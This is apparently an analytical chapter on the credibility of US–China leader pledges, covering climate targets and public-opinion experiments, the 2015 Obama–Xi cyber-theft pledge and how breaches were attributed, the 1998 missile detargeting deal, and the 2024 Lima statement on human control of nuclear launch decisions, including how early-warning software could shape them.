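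The pledge increased the share of respondents who preferred the 25% cut to doing nothing from 64% to 78%. It had a larger effect on the choice between the two cuts, raising support for the bigger one from 36% to 65%. Among Republicans, support for the 25% cut over inaction rose from 46% to 66%. Telling some respondents that the Paris Agreement has no penalties for breaking a pledge made no difference to their answers.

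These 14- and 29-point effects are larger than the 0-to-12-point penalty that earlier experiments found for breaking a promise to stay out of a war. One likely reason is that most respondents already wanted some action on emissions, so the pledge pushed them further in a direction they favored. A promise of military restraint toward a rival would often push against people's preferences. Tingley and Tomz also asked which policy people preferred, a milder test than asking whether they would turn against a president who chose the wrong one.

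The size of the pledge mattered. In a follow-up with 1,248 people, a 10% pledge reduced support for the 25% cut over the 10% cut to 28%, below the level with no pledge. A 30% pledge raised support to 57%, less than the 65% with a 25% pledge, because neither cut would meet the 30% pledge. People seem to judge a policy by whether it meets the pledged number.

In the second set of experiments, *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) examines what happens when other countries criticize a government for falling short. All 2,884 participants in the main experiment read that the United States had pledged a 25% cut. They then read what it had done and, in half the cases, that many countries had said it should be ashamed of itself.

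| What the government did after pledging a 25% cut | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

People strongly disapproved of a government that did nothing, with or without criticism from abroad. Everyone had read about the pledge, so the experiment cannot separate disapproval of the broken promise from a wish for climate policy. A government that delivered only a fifth of what it had promised kept most of its approval unless other countries objected. If other countries criticized only governments that fell short, a government would gain about 30 points of approval by moving from partial to full compliance, compared with 9 points if nobody criticized it.

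In a separate group, the government lost 8 points rather than 22 from criticism of the 5% cut when it apologized and promised to do more. It lost 16 when it told other countries not to meddle. In a further experiment in January 2021, criticism lowered the government's score by between 13 and 19 points, whether or not the critics were allies. This is mildly encouraging for promises between rivals, though the criticism in the scenario always came from many countries, and Americans might dismiss a complaint from Beijing alone.

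Tingley and Tomz measured approval of what the government did overall, and note that effects on the approval of particular politicians might have been smaller. This helps explain how Trump could leave the agreement twice and still win an election, even though only 17% of respondents approved of inaction.

People may also want to punish another country for breaking its word. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked 708 Americans, recruited online and disproportionately Democrats, about a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more. If the country had only stated its promise, 48% wanted to criticize it publicly and 37% wanted to cut off trade. If it had signed a treaty, these shares rose to 59% and 51%. A treaty increased support for punishment, but most of that support was present even when the promise was nonbinding. The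 experiment did not include a country that had made no promise, so some respondents may have been reacting to the pollution alone.

Only 2–3% wanted the United States to respond by burning more fossil fuel itself. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries that Tingley and Tomz reanalyzed, 86% of respondents, and 96% of those in China, wanted their country to act whether or not others did. China's reaction to the American withdrawals is consistent with these views, but the poll does not show that public opinion caused it.

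### Promises that come due under another leader

Publishing a number made the American failure easy to see. In the worked example of an arms pledge, cheating was worthwhile because the chance of detection was low. Here detection was certain, but the expected penalty was still close to zero because the leader who had made the promise had left office. None of Tingley and Tomz's experiments tests this situation. Their stories describe what "the government" pledged and later did, with no mention of a new president from the other party taking over in between.

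Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival is 90% sure that the president who signs a pledge would keep it, but gives a successor from the other party only a 20% chance of doing so. If each party is equally likely to hold office when the target falls due, the pledge has a 55% chance of being kept. Complete certainty about the signer's sincerity would raise this only to 60%. Under Martin's rule, a government that would lose twice as much from betrayal as it would gain from cooperation needs a chance of more than two-thirds, so it should refuse to cooperate in both cases. The signer cannot fix this with a costlier signal of sincerity, because the remaining doubt is about the successor.

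Some acts bind a president's successors better than others. A statute is harder to reverse than an agency's rule, and a finished wind farm usually keeps running whoever is president. Annual targets would also have helped, because other governments could have judged Obama's progress while he was still in office. But the 2014 text set the American deadline eight years after his presidency ended, with most of the extra effort due in the five years before that deadline.

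## The 2015 Obama–Xi pledge against commercial cyber theft

On September 25, 2015, ten months after the climate announcement, Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack into computers to steal trade secrets that would help businesses compete. This promise was much harder to check than the climate one because governments hack in secret. Security companies soon disagreed about whether China was keeping it, and by the end of 2018 the American and British governments had both accused China of breaking it.

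### What the two governments promised

The White House's *FACT SHEET: President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) states that neither government will conduct or "knowingly support" the hacking of intellectual property, including trade secrets, with the aim of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same English sentence, except that it names China first. The two documents share many passages almost word for word, including the whole section on cybersecurity.

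The Chinese wording in China Daily's bilingual version of the list (2015) differs slightly from the English. The leaders' spoken versions, recorded in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), also differ slightly.

| Version | Strength of the promise | Purpose that makes theft off-limits |
|---|---|---|
| White House and Chinese ministry, in English | Neither government "will" do it | Helping "companies or commercial sectors" |
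| Chinese-language text | Neither government "must" do it (*bude*) | Helping "its" companies or commercial sectors |
| Obama's remarks | Neither government "will" do it | "Commercial advantage" |
| Xi's remarks, as interpreted | Both governments "will not" do it | None stated |

The written versions are close enough that neither government could blame a later dispute on translation. Xi's spoken version is broader because, taken literally, it also rules out stealing designs for military use. But it leaves out the distinction that mattered most to Washington, between spying for national security, which the United States accepts that governments do, and spying to help companies, which is the only kind it objects to. According to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, no Chinese leader had recognized this distinction before the pledge.

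The pledge therefore did not cover ordinary espionage, and each government could keep hacking the other's ministries and armed forces without breaking it. Burke notes that neither leader explained how to distinguish hacking for national security from hacking for commercial gain.

Neither leader admitted that his government had engaged in commercial cyber theft. Obama said that the US government did not do it. *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement*, by the American security company CrowdStrike, quotes Xi as saying two days before the pledge that the Chinese government "does not engage in theft of commercial secrets in any form", and describes this as ordinary diplomatic face-saving. The denial also protected Xi at home. If the Chinese public believed that its government had never stolen trade secrets, it would probably see a later American accusation as an insult rather than as evidence of a broken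 promise.

The United States also could not punish cheating in kind. A government that signs an arms pledge can respond to cheating by resuming its own weapons program. The United States claimed never to have stolen trade secrets for its companies, so it could not retaliate by resuming the practice, and any punishment had to take another form.

The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which would first meet by the end of 2015 and then twice a year. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security would lead the American side, and the Chinese side would include the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Each government agreed to answer the other's requests for help with investigations and to report the results "as appropriate". Officials could escalate disputes over these requests through a hotline, which is a precedent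 for the AI incident channel in the Trump–Xi statements of 2026. The dialogue would review how quickly and how well each side answered requests, but it had no power to decide whether a government had stolen anything.

### The threat of sanctions

The United States began building up penalties more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. These were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* (2014). China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*.

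The officers were unlikely to stand trial in the United States, but sanctions could reach Chinese businesses. On April 1, 2015, Obama signed an executive order that let the government freeze the property of people and organizations behind serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. In August, news outlets reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. On September 16, six days before Xi arrived, Obama called such theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He told business leaders that the problem would "put significant strains on the bilateral relationship if not resolved", and that his administration was preparing measures to make this clear to China.

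A threat of this kind differs from an audience cost, which a leader bears for breaking a public commitment. The sanctions would have fallen on Chinese companies and individuals. Obama's order applied to hackers whether or not Xi had promised anything, so the pledge did not create the penalty that was supposed to enforce it.

A government that had given up commercial cyber theft for good would refrain from it under threat of sanctions, but so might one that planned to resume when the threat faded. The two would behave alike for as long as the threat lasted. Chinese restraint in the months after the summit could therefore show Washington that Beijing wanted to avoid sanctions, but not what it would do without the threat.

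Of the two leaders, Obama was more likely to have tied his hands that September. He had threatened sanctions in public, so he would have looked weak if he had ignored an obvious breach, and experiments suggest that Americans punish presidents for empty threats. Xi's promise gave him a respectable reason to delay sanctions, but he kept the threat in place. At the news conference he said the question was now "are words followed by actions?" and that he had told Xi he would use sanctions and other tools against cyber criminals "either retrospectively or prospectively".

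### What the security companies found

Nine months later, the American security company FireEye published the first detailed study of Chinese compliance, *Redline Drawn* (2016). The study covers the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests. FireEye drew on its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring of clients' networks and data from its security products. It counted a compromise only if hackers had entered a network remotely, and found 262 compromises, of which 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

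The monthly number of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop shortly before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye could see only part of what Chinese hackers did, and which part depended on where it had customers. Its totals also included ordinary espionage, which the pledge allowed. The figures for the last few months may also be too low, because victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. Still, FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a decline.

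Some hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their victims included semiconductor makers, an aerospace company and a healthcare organization. The hackers installed backdoors, collected passwords and, in at least two cases, appeared to be preparing files for removal. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets being taken from any of these networks after the pledge, but it could not rule out theft.

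CrowdStrike had judged the pledge less favorably three weeks after the summit. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) reported that the company's software had blocked attacks on five technology and two pharmaceutical firms, beginning the day after the pledge. Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of CrowdStrike, told reporters, "We've seen no change in behavior", according to PBS. CrowdStrike attributed the attacks to hackers affiliated with the Chinese government and inferred from the targets that the hackers mainly wanted trade secrets.

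Critics objected to both steps. emptywheel's *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof* (2015) pointed out that even if the Chinese government was behind the attacks, that would not prove a commercial motive. It also noted that CrowdStrike's chief technology officer had sounded less certain about the hackers' identity in an interview. Carr (2015), in *How "Hat-tribution" on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, thought the Chinese government might well be keeping the pledge.

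CrowdStrike's and FireEye's findings are compatible because CrowdStrike counted failed attempts over three weeks, while FireEye counted successful break-ins over more than three years. Three weeks is also a short time for a new policy to reach every hacking unit and contractor. By June 2016, private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be abiding by the pledge, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

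### Did the pledge cause the decline?

The decline began in mid-2014, so the pledge cannot have started it. The pledge could have prolonged the decline by giving Xi a reason to keep restraints he might otherwise have relaxed, but FireEye's count cannot show how much hacking there would have been without the pledge.

American pressure fits the timing better. Break-ins were still frequent in April 2014, prosecutors charged the five officers in May, and the decline began around then. FireEye considered the indictments and the threat of sanctions a likely cause, along with the public exposure of Chinese hacking units since 2013. The same pressure may have reduced the hacking and later led to the pledge. The timing doesn't prove this, though, because Xi was also changing the Chinese armed forces in the same period.

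Xi had announced a campaign against corruption in January 2013, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new Communist Party group on internet security. Both moves could have reduced hacking by officers who used military computers and staff to steal secrets for private profit. The largest reorganization of the armed forces came on December 31, 2015, too late to have started the decline, though it may have helped sustain it. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reports that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that Xi's own changes had played a part.

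If discipline at home was the main cause, Xi gave up little by making the pledge. He could offer Washington restraint that he already wanted for his own reasons, much as China had pledged a peak in emissions that it already expected. Washington would then have had good reason to expect compliance, but only as long as Beijing's own reasons lasted.

However, FireEye found no coordinated change among the groups, which is evidence against a simple order from the top. One group kept using the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another apparently stopped attacking American organizations but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye doubted that the government controlled all the groups to the same degree, since they included contractors, patriotic amateurs and criminals as well as officials. An order from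 Xi may therefore have restrained some of them and hardly affected others.

Hackers could also have become harder to catch, but this is unlikely to account for the whole decline. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, and some of the new ones had features to avoid detection. FireEye detected 70 break-ins in April 2014 and five in May 2016. If the hackers had been equally active in both months, their chance of being caught would have had to fall by a factor of about 14. Nearly all the groups would have had to get much better at hiding within two years, and at least one of them had not changed its methods at all.

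Fewer break-ins can still do as much damage. FireEye described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused" and still successful. A hacker who breaks into a managed service provider, a company that runs computer systems for other businesses, may reach many of its clients. US prosecutors later accused Chinese hackers of doing this. Counts of compromised networks may therefore exaggerate how much the theft of secrets declined.

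Some activity also moved to other countries. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that by June 2016 researchers were seeing new attacks on Russian government agencies and technology firms, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea. Much of this was probably ordinary espionage, which the pledge allowed. But the pledge ruled out theft for commercial gain wherever the victim was, so a Chinese hacker who stole from a Japanese manufacturer for a Chinese competitor would also have broken it.

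Most plausibly, Xi's domestic changes and American pressure started the decline, and the pledge at most helped to sustain it. Stealthier methods probably made the decline look larger than it was.

### Who could prove a breach

To prove that China had broken its pledge, an accuser had to show that hackers had entered a network, that the Chinese government had directed or knowingly supported them, and that the purpose was to help companies. Suppose, hypothetically, that the accuser detects 80% of the intrusions that violate the pledge, can tie 60% of those to the government, and can show a commercial purpose in half of that group. The accuser could then prove only 24% of violations, less than the 30% needed to deter cheating in the earlier worked example.

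Security companies are often the first to see an intrusion because their software runs on the victims' computers. They can also publish what they find. FireEye's analysts collect clues such as the language settings in malicious software, the hours hackers work and the tools they reuse, and never expect a "smoking gun". Hackers can plant false clues, but over time they tend to make mistakes that expose them.

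The link to the government is harder to establish. At the news conference, Obama said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behavior of 1.3 billion people. Obama said he completely understood. His response was reasonable, but it gave Beijing an excuse for any theft it could attribute to a private hacker. The word "knowingly" in the pledge allowed much the same excuse.

Purpose is the hardest part to prove, because the accuser needs to know what happened to the data after the theft. FireEye often saw hackers take information, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security and economic ends equally well. In August 2014, before the pledge, American prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of designs for American military aircraft, and treated the case as economic espionage. If hackers had stolen the same designs after the pledge, Beijing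 could have argued that it wanted them for its air force.

Intelligence agencies may know more than private companies about who ordered a theft and who received the results, but they have reason to keep it secret. The law firm Akin Gump warned in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* that the United States might not always want to document its proof, for fear of revealing sensitive intelligence. An accusation without published evidence is easy for China to deny and for other countries to ignore. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had also drawn attention to American hacking, which FireEye thought had weakened Washington's position against China.

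Prosecutors have to put more evidence on the record, which takes time. The 2014 charges included a 2010 break-in at U.S. Steel, so the company had waited about four years for a public accusation. CrowdStrike published findings of new attacks three weeks after the pledge, but critics immediately disputed them. Washington therefore had to choose between responding quickly on contested evidence and waiting for better evidence. Waiting would give a government time to profit from stolen technology before it was punished.

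By 2018, US agencies were giving different public accounts of whether China was keeping the pledge. The Office of the US Trade Representative had begun investigating Chinese trade practices in August 2017. In its report the following spring, it accused China of systematically hacking foreign companies, according to Asia Times, and claimed that China had violated the 2015 agreement. But in July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might pursue further dialogue, as Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. A Chinese official could have cited the State Department's caution to dispute the trade office's conclusion.

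The clearest official accusation came on December 20, 2018, when the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed charges against two Chinese hackers, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Prosecutors accused them of working with the Ministry of State Security as part of a group known as APT10, and of taking part in intrusions that ran for more than a decade, into 2018. The two allegedly stole data from at least 45 American technology companies and government agencies, including a NASA laboratory (The Washington Times, 2018). That number overstates the violations of the pledge, which did not prohibit spying on government agencies.

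Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the alleged conduct violated China's commitment. The journalist Eric Geller reported that researchers and intelligence officials had considered the agreement dead for months. Britain joined the accusation the same day. Its foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, cited promises China had made to the United Kingdom in 2015 and as a member of the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

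One lasting effect of the Obama–Xi pledge was the G20 promise of November 2015, in which the group's leaders adopted almost the same wording. China had now made the commitment to other countries as well, so when Britain accused China of breaking it in 2018, it could cite a promise made to Britain. Third states might impose an audience cost in this way, but only after they make an accusation, and Britain's came more than three years after the pledge.

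### Why the restraint did not last

The 2018 charges suggest that some commercial hacking never stopped, though the people doing it may have changed. The 2014 defendants were military officers, while the 2018 defendants worked for a company in Tianjin and allegedly had ties to the Ministry of State Security. Xi's reforms may have restrained the armed forces more than they restrained the ministry and its contractors. Two indictments are weak evidence for this, since they show only whom American prosecutors chose to charge.

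Burke considers several reasons for the pledge's decline. China may never have intended to keep it for long, and may have signed because it fitted the changes Xi was already making to his armed forces. Xi may also have seen it as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Trump took office. Xi stayed in power, but Obama, who had threatened to enforce the pledge, left office. In the climate case, the departing president had made the American promise himself, and he left before it fell due.

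The line between commercial and security espionage was undefined, which gave Beijing another way to avoid the pledge's limits. Many new technologies have both civilian and military uses, so Chinese leaders could regard stealing them as a matter of national security. Burke adds that the Trump administration weakened the distinction by treating economic security as part of national security. If Washington could restrict trade with China on security grounds, Beijing could more easily claim that stealing industrial technology served its own security.

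The trade conflict cannot have caused the earliest alleged violations, because the United States alleged them before it imposed the tariffs. But it removed much of China's incentive for restraint. The 2015 list of outcomes that contained the hacking pledge also recorded an American commitment to stay open to Chinese investment. It made a bilateral investment treaty a top economic priority and repeated a promise to encourage exports of civilian high technology. Xi had a cooperative economic relationship to protect, and sanctions would have damaged it. By late 2018 the United States was using tariffs and investment restrictions against China anyway.

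The tariffs were also a poor substitute for the threat of 2015. Hacking was only one of four unfair practices the trade office had identified. Others included pressuring foreign companies to transfer technology and buying firms to obtain their know-how. If China had stopped only the hacking, it would have had no assurance that the tariffs would end. A penalty works as an incentive only if a country can avoid it by behaving well, and the penalty no longer depended mainly on whether China kept its promise about hacking.

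Because of the trade talks, China then avoided the penalty that Obama had threatened. The Trump administration had planned to sanction Chinese organizations that benefited from the APT10 thefts but held off to avoid unsettling the talks, according to a news report in Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*. Some officials privately complained that the indictments would do little on their own. Washington had been ready to risk a summit in 2015 over hacking that China denied, but in 2018 it put the trade talks first, even after charging the hackers and declaring the promise broken.

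## Two pledges that could not be checked: missile targeting in 1998 and nuclear launch decisions in 2024

Security companies could find traces of the hacking that China had promised to stop, but the United States and China have also made two promises about nuclear weapons that neither could check. In June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to target strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Whether a government keeps either promise depends on computer settings and command procedures that it keeps secret, especially from its main rival.

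### How detargeting works

A long-range missile's guidance computer must have the target's location before launch. Detargeting changes the targeting data that the computer stores from day to day, but it leaves the missile, the warhead, the launch crew and the government's plans for nuclear war in place.

The 1998 agreement followed one that Clinton had made with Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, in January 1994 to detarget their strategic missiles by May 30 of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* describes how the United States did so. The Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper missiles no longer contained any targeting information. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance system aligned, so the military gave it coordinates in the open ocean.

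Either side could reverse the change within seconds or minutes. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Blair (1997) told a congressional subcommittee that Russian missiles kept their wartime targets in memory. The Russian General Staff could re-aim all its silo-based missiles at the United States in ten seconds with one order over a computer network. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said American missiles could switch back just as quickly.

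Detargeting could still matter in an accident. According to Blair, an American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean, but a Russian one would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. If Blair is right, the way the two countries carried out the pledge protected Russians more than Americans.

The 1994 agreement did not provide for verification. An inspector would have had to read the missile's guidance computer, and a technician could have changed the setting as soon as the inspector left. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* mentioned that each computer could be fitted with a tamper-proof tag that the other side could read remotely. Verification was therefore difficult but possible. However, a tag that revealed every change would also warn the rival that a missile force was preparing to fire, and few generals would accept that.

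According to The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, Russia's generals did not object to the promise and confirmed that national security had not suffered "in the least". Some experts wanted the nuclear powers to store warheads apart from their missiles, which would have slowed an attack much more and so required the generals to give something up.

### The promise China wanted instead

China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. In January 1994 it proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other four established nuclear states, according to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. That September, China and Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim them at each other.

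The United States wanted only detargeting. The Acronym Institute records that each government rejected the other's proposals in November 1996. *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reports that American officials tried again before Jiang's visit to Washington in October 1997, but China still insisted on linking the two promises.

Erlanger gave two American reasons for refusing to promise no first use. First, US strategists considered such a promise essentially meaningless and impossible to verify. This was a weak argument, because the same was true of the detargeting promise that Washington was seeking. Second, Japan and other Asian partners relied on American nuclear weapons for protection and might have felt less safe if the United States had ruled out using them first. Washington evidently expected its allies to take the promise seriously, so making it would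 have done real diplomatic damage. Beijing would therefore have learned more about American intentions from it than from detargeting.

China gave way at the last moment. On June 26, 1998, the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, still did not know whether there would be an agreement. He called the American position on no first use "a bottom red line" (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry and National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998). The next day Jiang announced the detargeting agreement and restated China's own promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A reporter asked what the United States had conceded, and Clinton said it had conceded nothing. Jiang then repeated his statements one at a time, saying "Full stop" after each (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing*, 1998).

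The agreement applied to strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control", a phrase that also appears in the Chinese account in Beijing Review (2009). When a reporter asked whether this referred to weapons at NATO bases in Europe, Berger said it meant all missiles under American control and declined to be more specific. Another reporter asked again later in the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), and Berger offered to discuss it in private. The public did not know exactly which weapons the agreed wording covered.

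### What the 1998 agreement changed

Clinton said that detargeting would "completely eliminate" the possibility of an accidental launch. This was wrong, because a missile's target setting affects where it goes, not whether it launches. He also presented the agreement as a sign of mutual trust and a helpful counterweight to India and Pakistan's recent nuclear tests.

The White House press secretary, Mike McCurry, had been more careful eleven days earlier. In *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1998), he conceded that a country can quickly change its missiles' targets. He defended such agreements as "a commentary on what your doctrine is", arguing that a country that does not aim its missiles at a rival is not poised to strike first. But a country that can re-aim its missiles in seconds may be just as ready to strike as one that keeps them aimed.

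Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that critics replied that the promise was largely symbolic and nobody could verify it. J. Michael Waller, a harsh critic of Clinton, called it "militarily meaningless" but thought it gave the president a popular line for speeches. McCurry had already conceded most of the technical point.

The United States did not have to do anything to comply. A Pentagon spokesman said a week after the announcement that American missiles had not been pointed at any country since the 1994 agreement with Russia. According to a history of US nuclear planning by the Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, China kept its DF-5 missiles, the ones that could reach the United States, without their warheads. If so, an accidental launch could not have caused a nuclear explosion in an American city,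 whatever the target setting. But American intelligence may not have been confident that the warheads were stored separately, according to the federation's guide to Chinese missiles.

American planning against China expanded in the same period. In November 1997, Clinton signed a directive that broadened the list of Chinese sites the United States might strike in a nuclear war. In October 1998, less than four months after the agreement, the military completed a war plan that formally included China for the first time since the early 1980s. The plan gave the president a couple of limited options for attacking China's nuclear forces, leadership and critical industries, each using a handful of weapons from submarines and bombers.

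This did not break the promise, because officers can plan a strike without loading its coordinates into a missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* distinguishes symbolic detargeting from "nontargeting", which would constrain the plans. But the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) used the heading "Non-targeting" for the agreement, so a Chinese official who later learned of the new war plan could reasonably have felt misled.

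The practice of not aiming missiles at their wartime targets lasted. NTI's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* notes that a later American nuclear review endorsed the continued use of open-ocean targets. But the United States had adopted the practice before its 1998 agreement with China, so the practice's survival is weak evidence that the agreement restrained anyone.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

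Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under "human control". The sentence recording this agreement does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, just before a call for prudence in military uses. The readout does not define human control or describe any way to check it.

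The leaders signed no joint text, but each government issued a readout, and both readouts recorded the point about nuclear weapons. The two differed more in emphasis than in content. The American readout put the nuclear sentence in a list of practical steps on AI. The Chinese account, by Han and Yang, two reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, emphasized Xi's lessons from the previous four years, one of which was that governments should keep their word. Xi said that China did what it promised, and that America would damage its own image if it said one thing and did another. He mentioned AI more generally, alongside climate change, as a global challenge that required cooperation.

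The United States already had a broader policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In October 2024 the Biden administration added a prohibition in a national security memorandum, which GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, not the warnings and advice that inform it.

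In December 2024, Congress used the annual defense authorization act to make it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. This gave the policy a firmer basis, since a president cannot repeal a statute. But Congress was not simply responding to the Lima meeting, because members had introduced a bill against autonomous nuclear launch in 2023.

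China had not stated such a policy before, according to a public radio report carried by WUTC (2024). But it had little use for automated launch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that China still keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so people would have to mount the warheads before most of the missiles could be fired. A country that promises not to strike first also has less need to launch within minutes, as long as it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack.

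In September 2024, China had declined to endorse a text on military AI from an international conference in Seoul that also called for human control over nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, what had changed, he said he could not speak for Beijing (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

Beijing may have objected to the setting more than to the principle. In July 2024 it had suspended arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it may not have wanted to grant a nuclear agreement soon afterward. It had also long preferred to discuss no first use. Making a promise directly to an American president, at a meeting that Xi hosted, may have been more attractive than signing a document from Seoul alongside many other countries. These are inferences, since China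 did not explain its change of position.

### Would a dishonest government have refused?

Both promises were easy to make. In 1998 the United States promised to continue what it was already doing, and China, if it did anything, only had to change a targeting setting. In 2024 both governments endorsed a principle that their policies or forces already reflected. China did give up some bargaining power in 1998 by dropping its demand for no first use. That suggests Jiang wanted a successful summit, but it is not evidence of where Chinese missiles were aimed.

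A government that meant to cheat would have had little reason to refuse either promise. It could have announced detargeting and left its missiles as they were, or affirmed human control while developing software to launch missiles automatically. Because honest and dishonest governments would make the same promises, a rival that was 40% sure of the other side's honesty before the announcement should still be about 40% sure afterward.

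Although rivals could not check the promise of human control, it could still give them some information. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might want its rival to believe that retaliation would be automatic. Promising that a human would always decide would weaken that deterrent, so such a government might refuse. Making the promise is therefore weak evidence that a government does not want to deter its rival with an automatic system, though it could still have built one in secret.

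A breach would also be almost impossible to detect. A defector or a leaked document might expose one, but the government could deny the claim and refuse to let anyone inspect its computers. Without such a disclosure, the first public evidence of a broken targeting promise might be a missile in flight. If the chance of detection were one in 200, even a penalty of 1,000 on the scale of the earlier worked example would not deter an exploiter who stood to gain 6, because the expected penalty would be 5.

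Voters, legislators and allies could hardly punish a breach they never discovered. The main reason to expect either government to keep these pledges is that it probably wants to anyway. Leaders do not want a missile to hit a foreign city by mistake, and they have good reason to keep the power to start a nuclear war in their own hands. Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides share interests, as Beijing and Washington do here, though they would have shared these interests without the summits.

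### Human control when software gives the warning

A further problem with the phrase "human control" is that control is a matter of degree and can weaken long before a machine gives the order to fire. Targeting does not have this problem, because at any moment a missile's computer either contains a particular target or does not.

A nuclear launch decision starts with data from satellites and radars. Officers or software judge whether the signals show an attack, how many missiles are coming and where they will land. Others prepare a list of possible responses. A leader then chooses, and crews carry out the order. A government could use AI for every step before the leader's choice and still truthfully say that a human made the decision.

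The leader may have very little time to question the software's output. Blair described a Russian procedure that allowed 15 minutes, including three or four to detect an attack and another three or four for the leadership to decide. In January 1995 a Norwegian scientific rocket set off a false alarm that led to an emergency conference with President Yeltsin, who could not have examined the raw radar data in the three or four minutes allowed for a decision.

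The way a warning is presented can strongly affect a leader's judgment, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real, because false alarms are about 100 times as common as attacks. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 100, that figure rises to about 99%. The leader sees only the final estimate. If the software uses the crisis odds when there is no crisis, a leader in full control of the launch order may be nearly certain of an attack that is not happening.

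This problem may grow as China improves its ability to detect missiles. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi warn that an early-warning system that lets China launch before incoming missiles arrive could misidentify an American missile test as an attack. Their warning is not about AI, but a government that gives itself only minutes to respond has more reason to let software interpret the signals.

Officers can also make the decision in advance. Russia has a backup system called Perimeter, which Blair says Russians nickname the "dead hand". If the leadership cannot get a clear picture of an apparent attack, or does not authorize retaliation in time, the General Staff can activate Perimeter so that Russia will strike back almost automatically even if an attack kills its leaders. The Lima sentence does not settle whether humans control such a system. A government could argue that they do because officers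 switch it on, while critics could answer that nobody decides to fire when the missiles launch.

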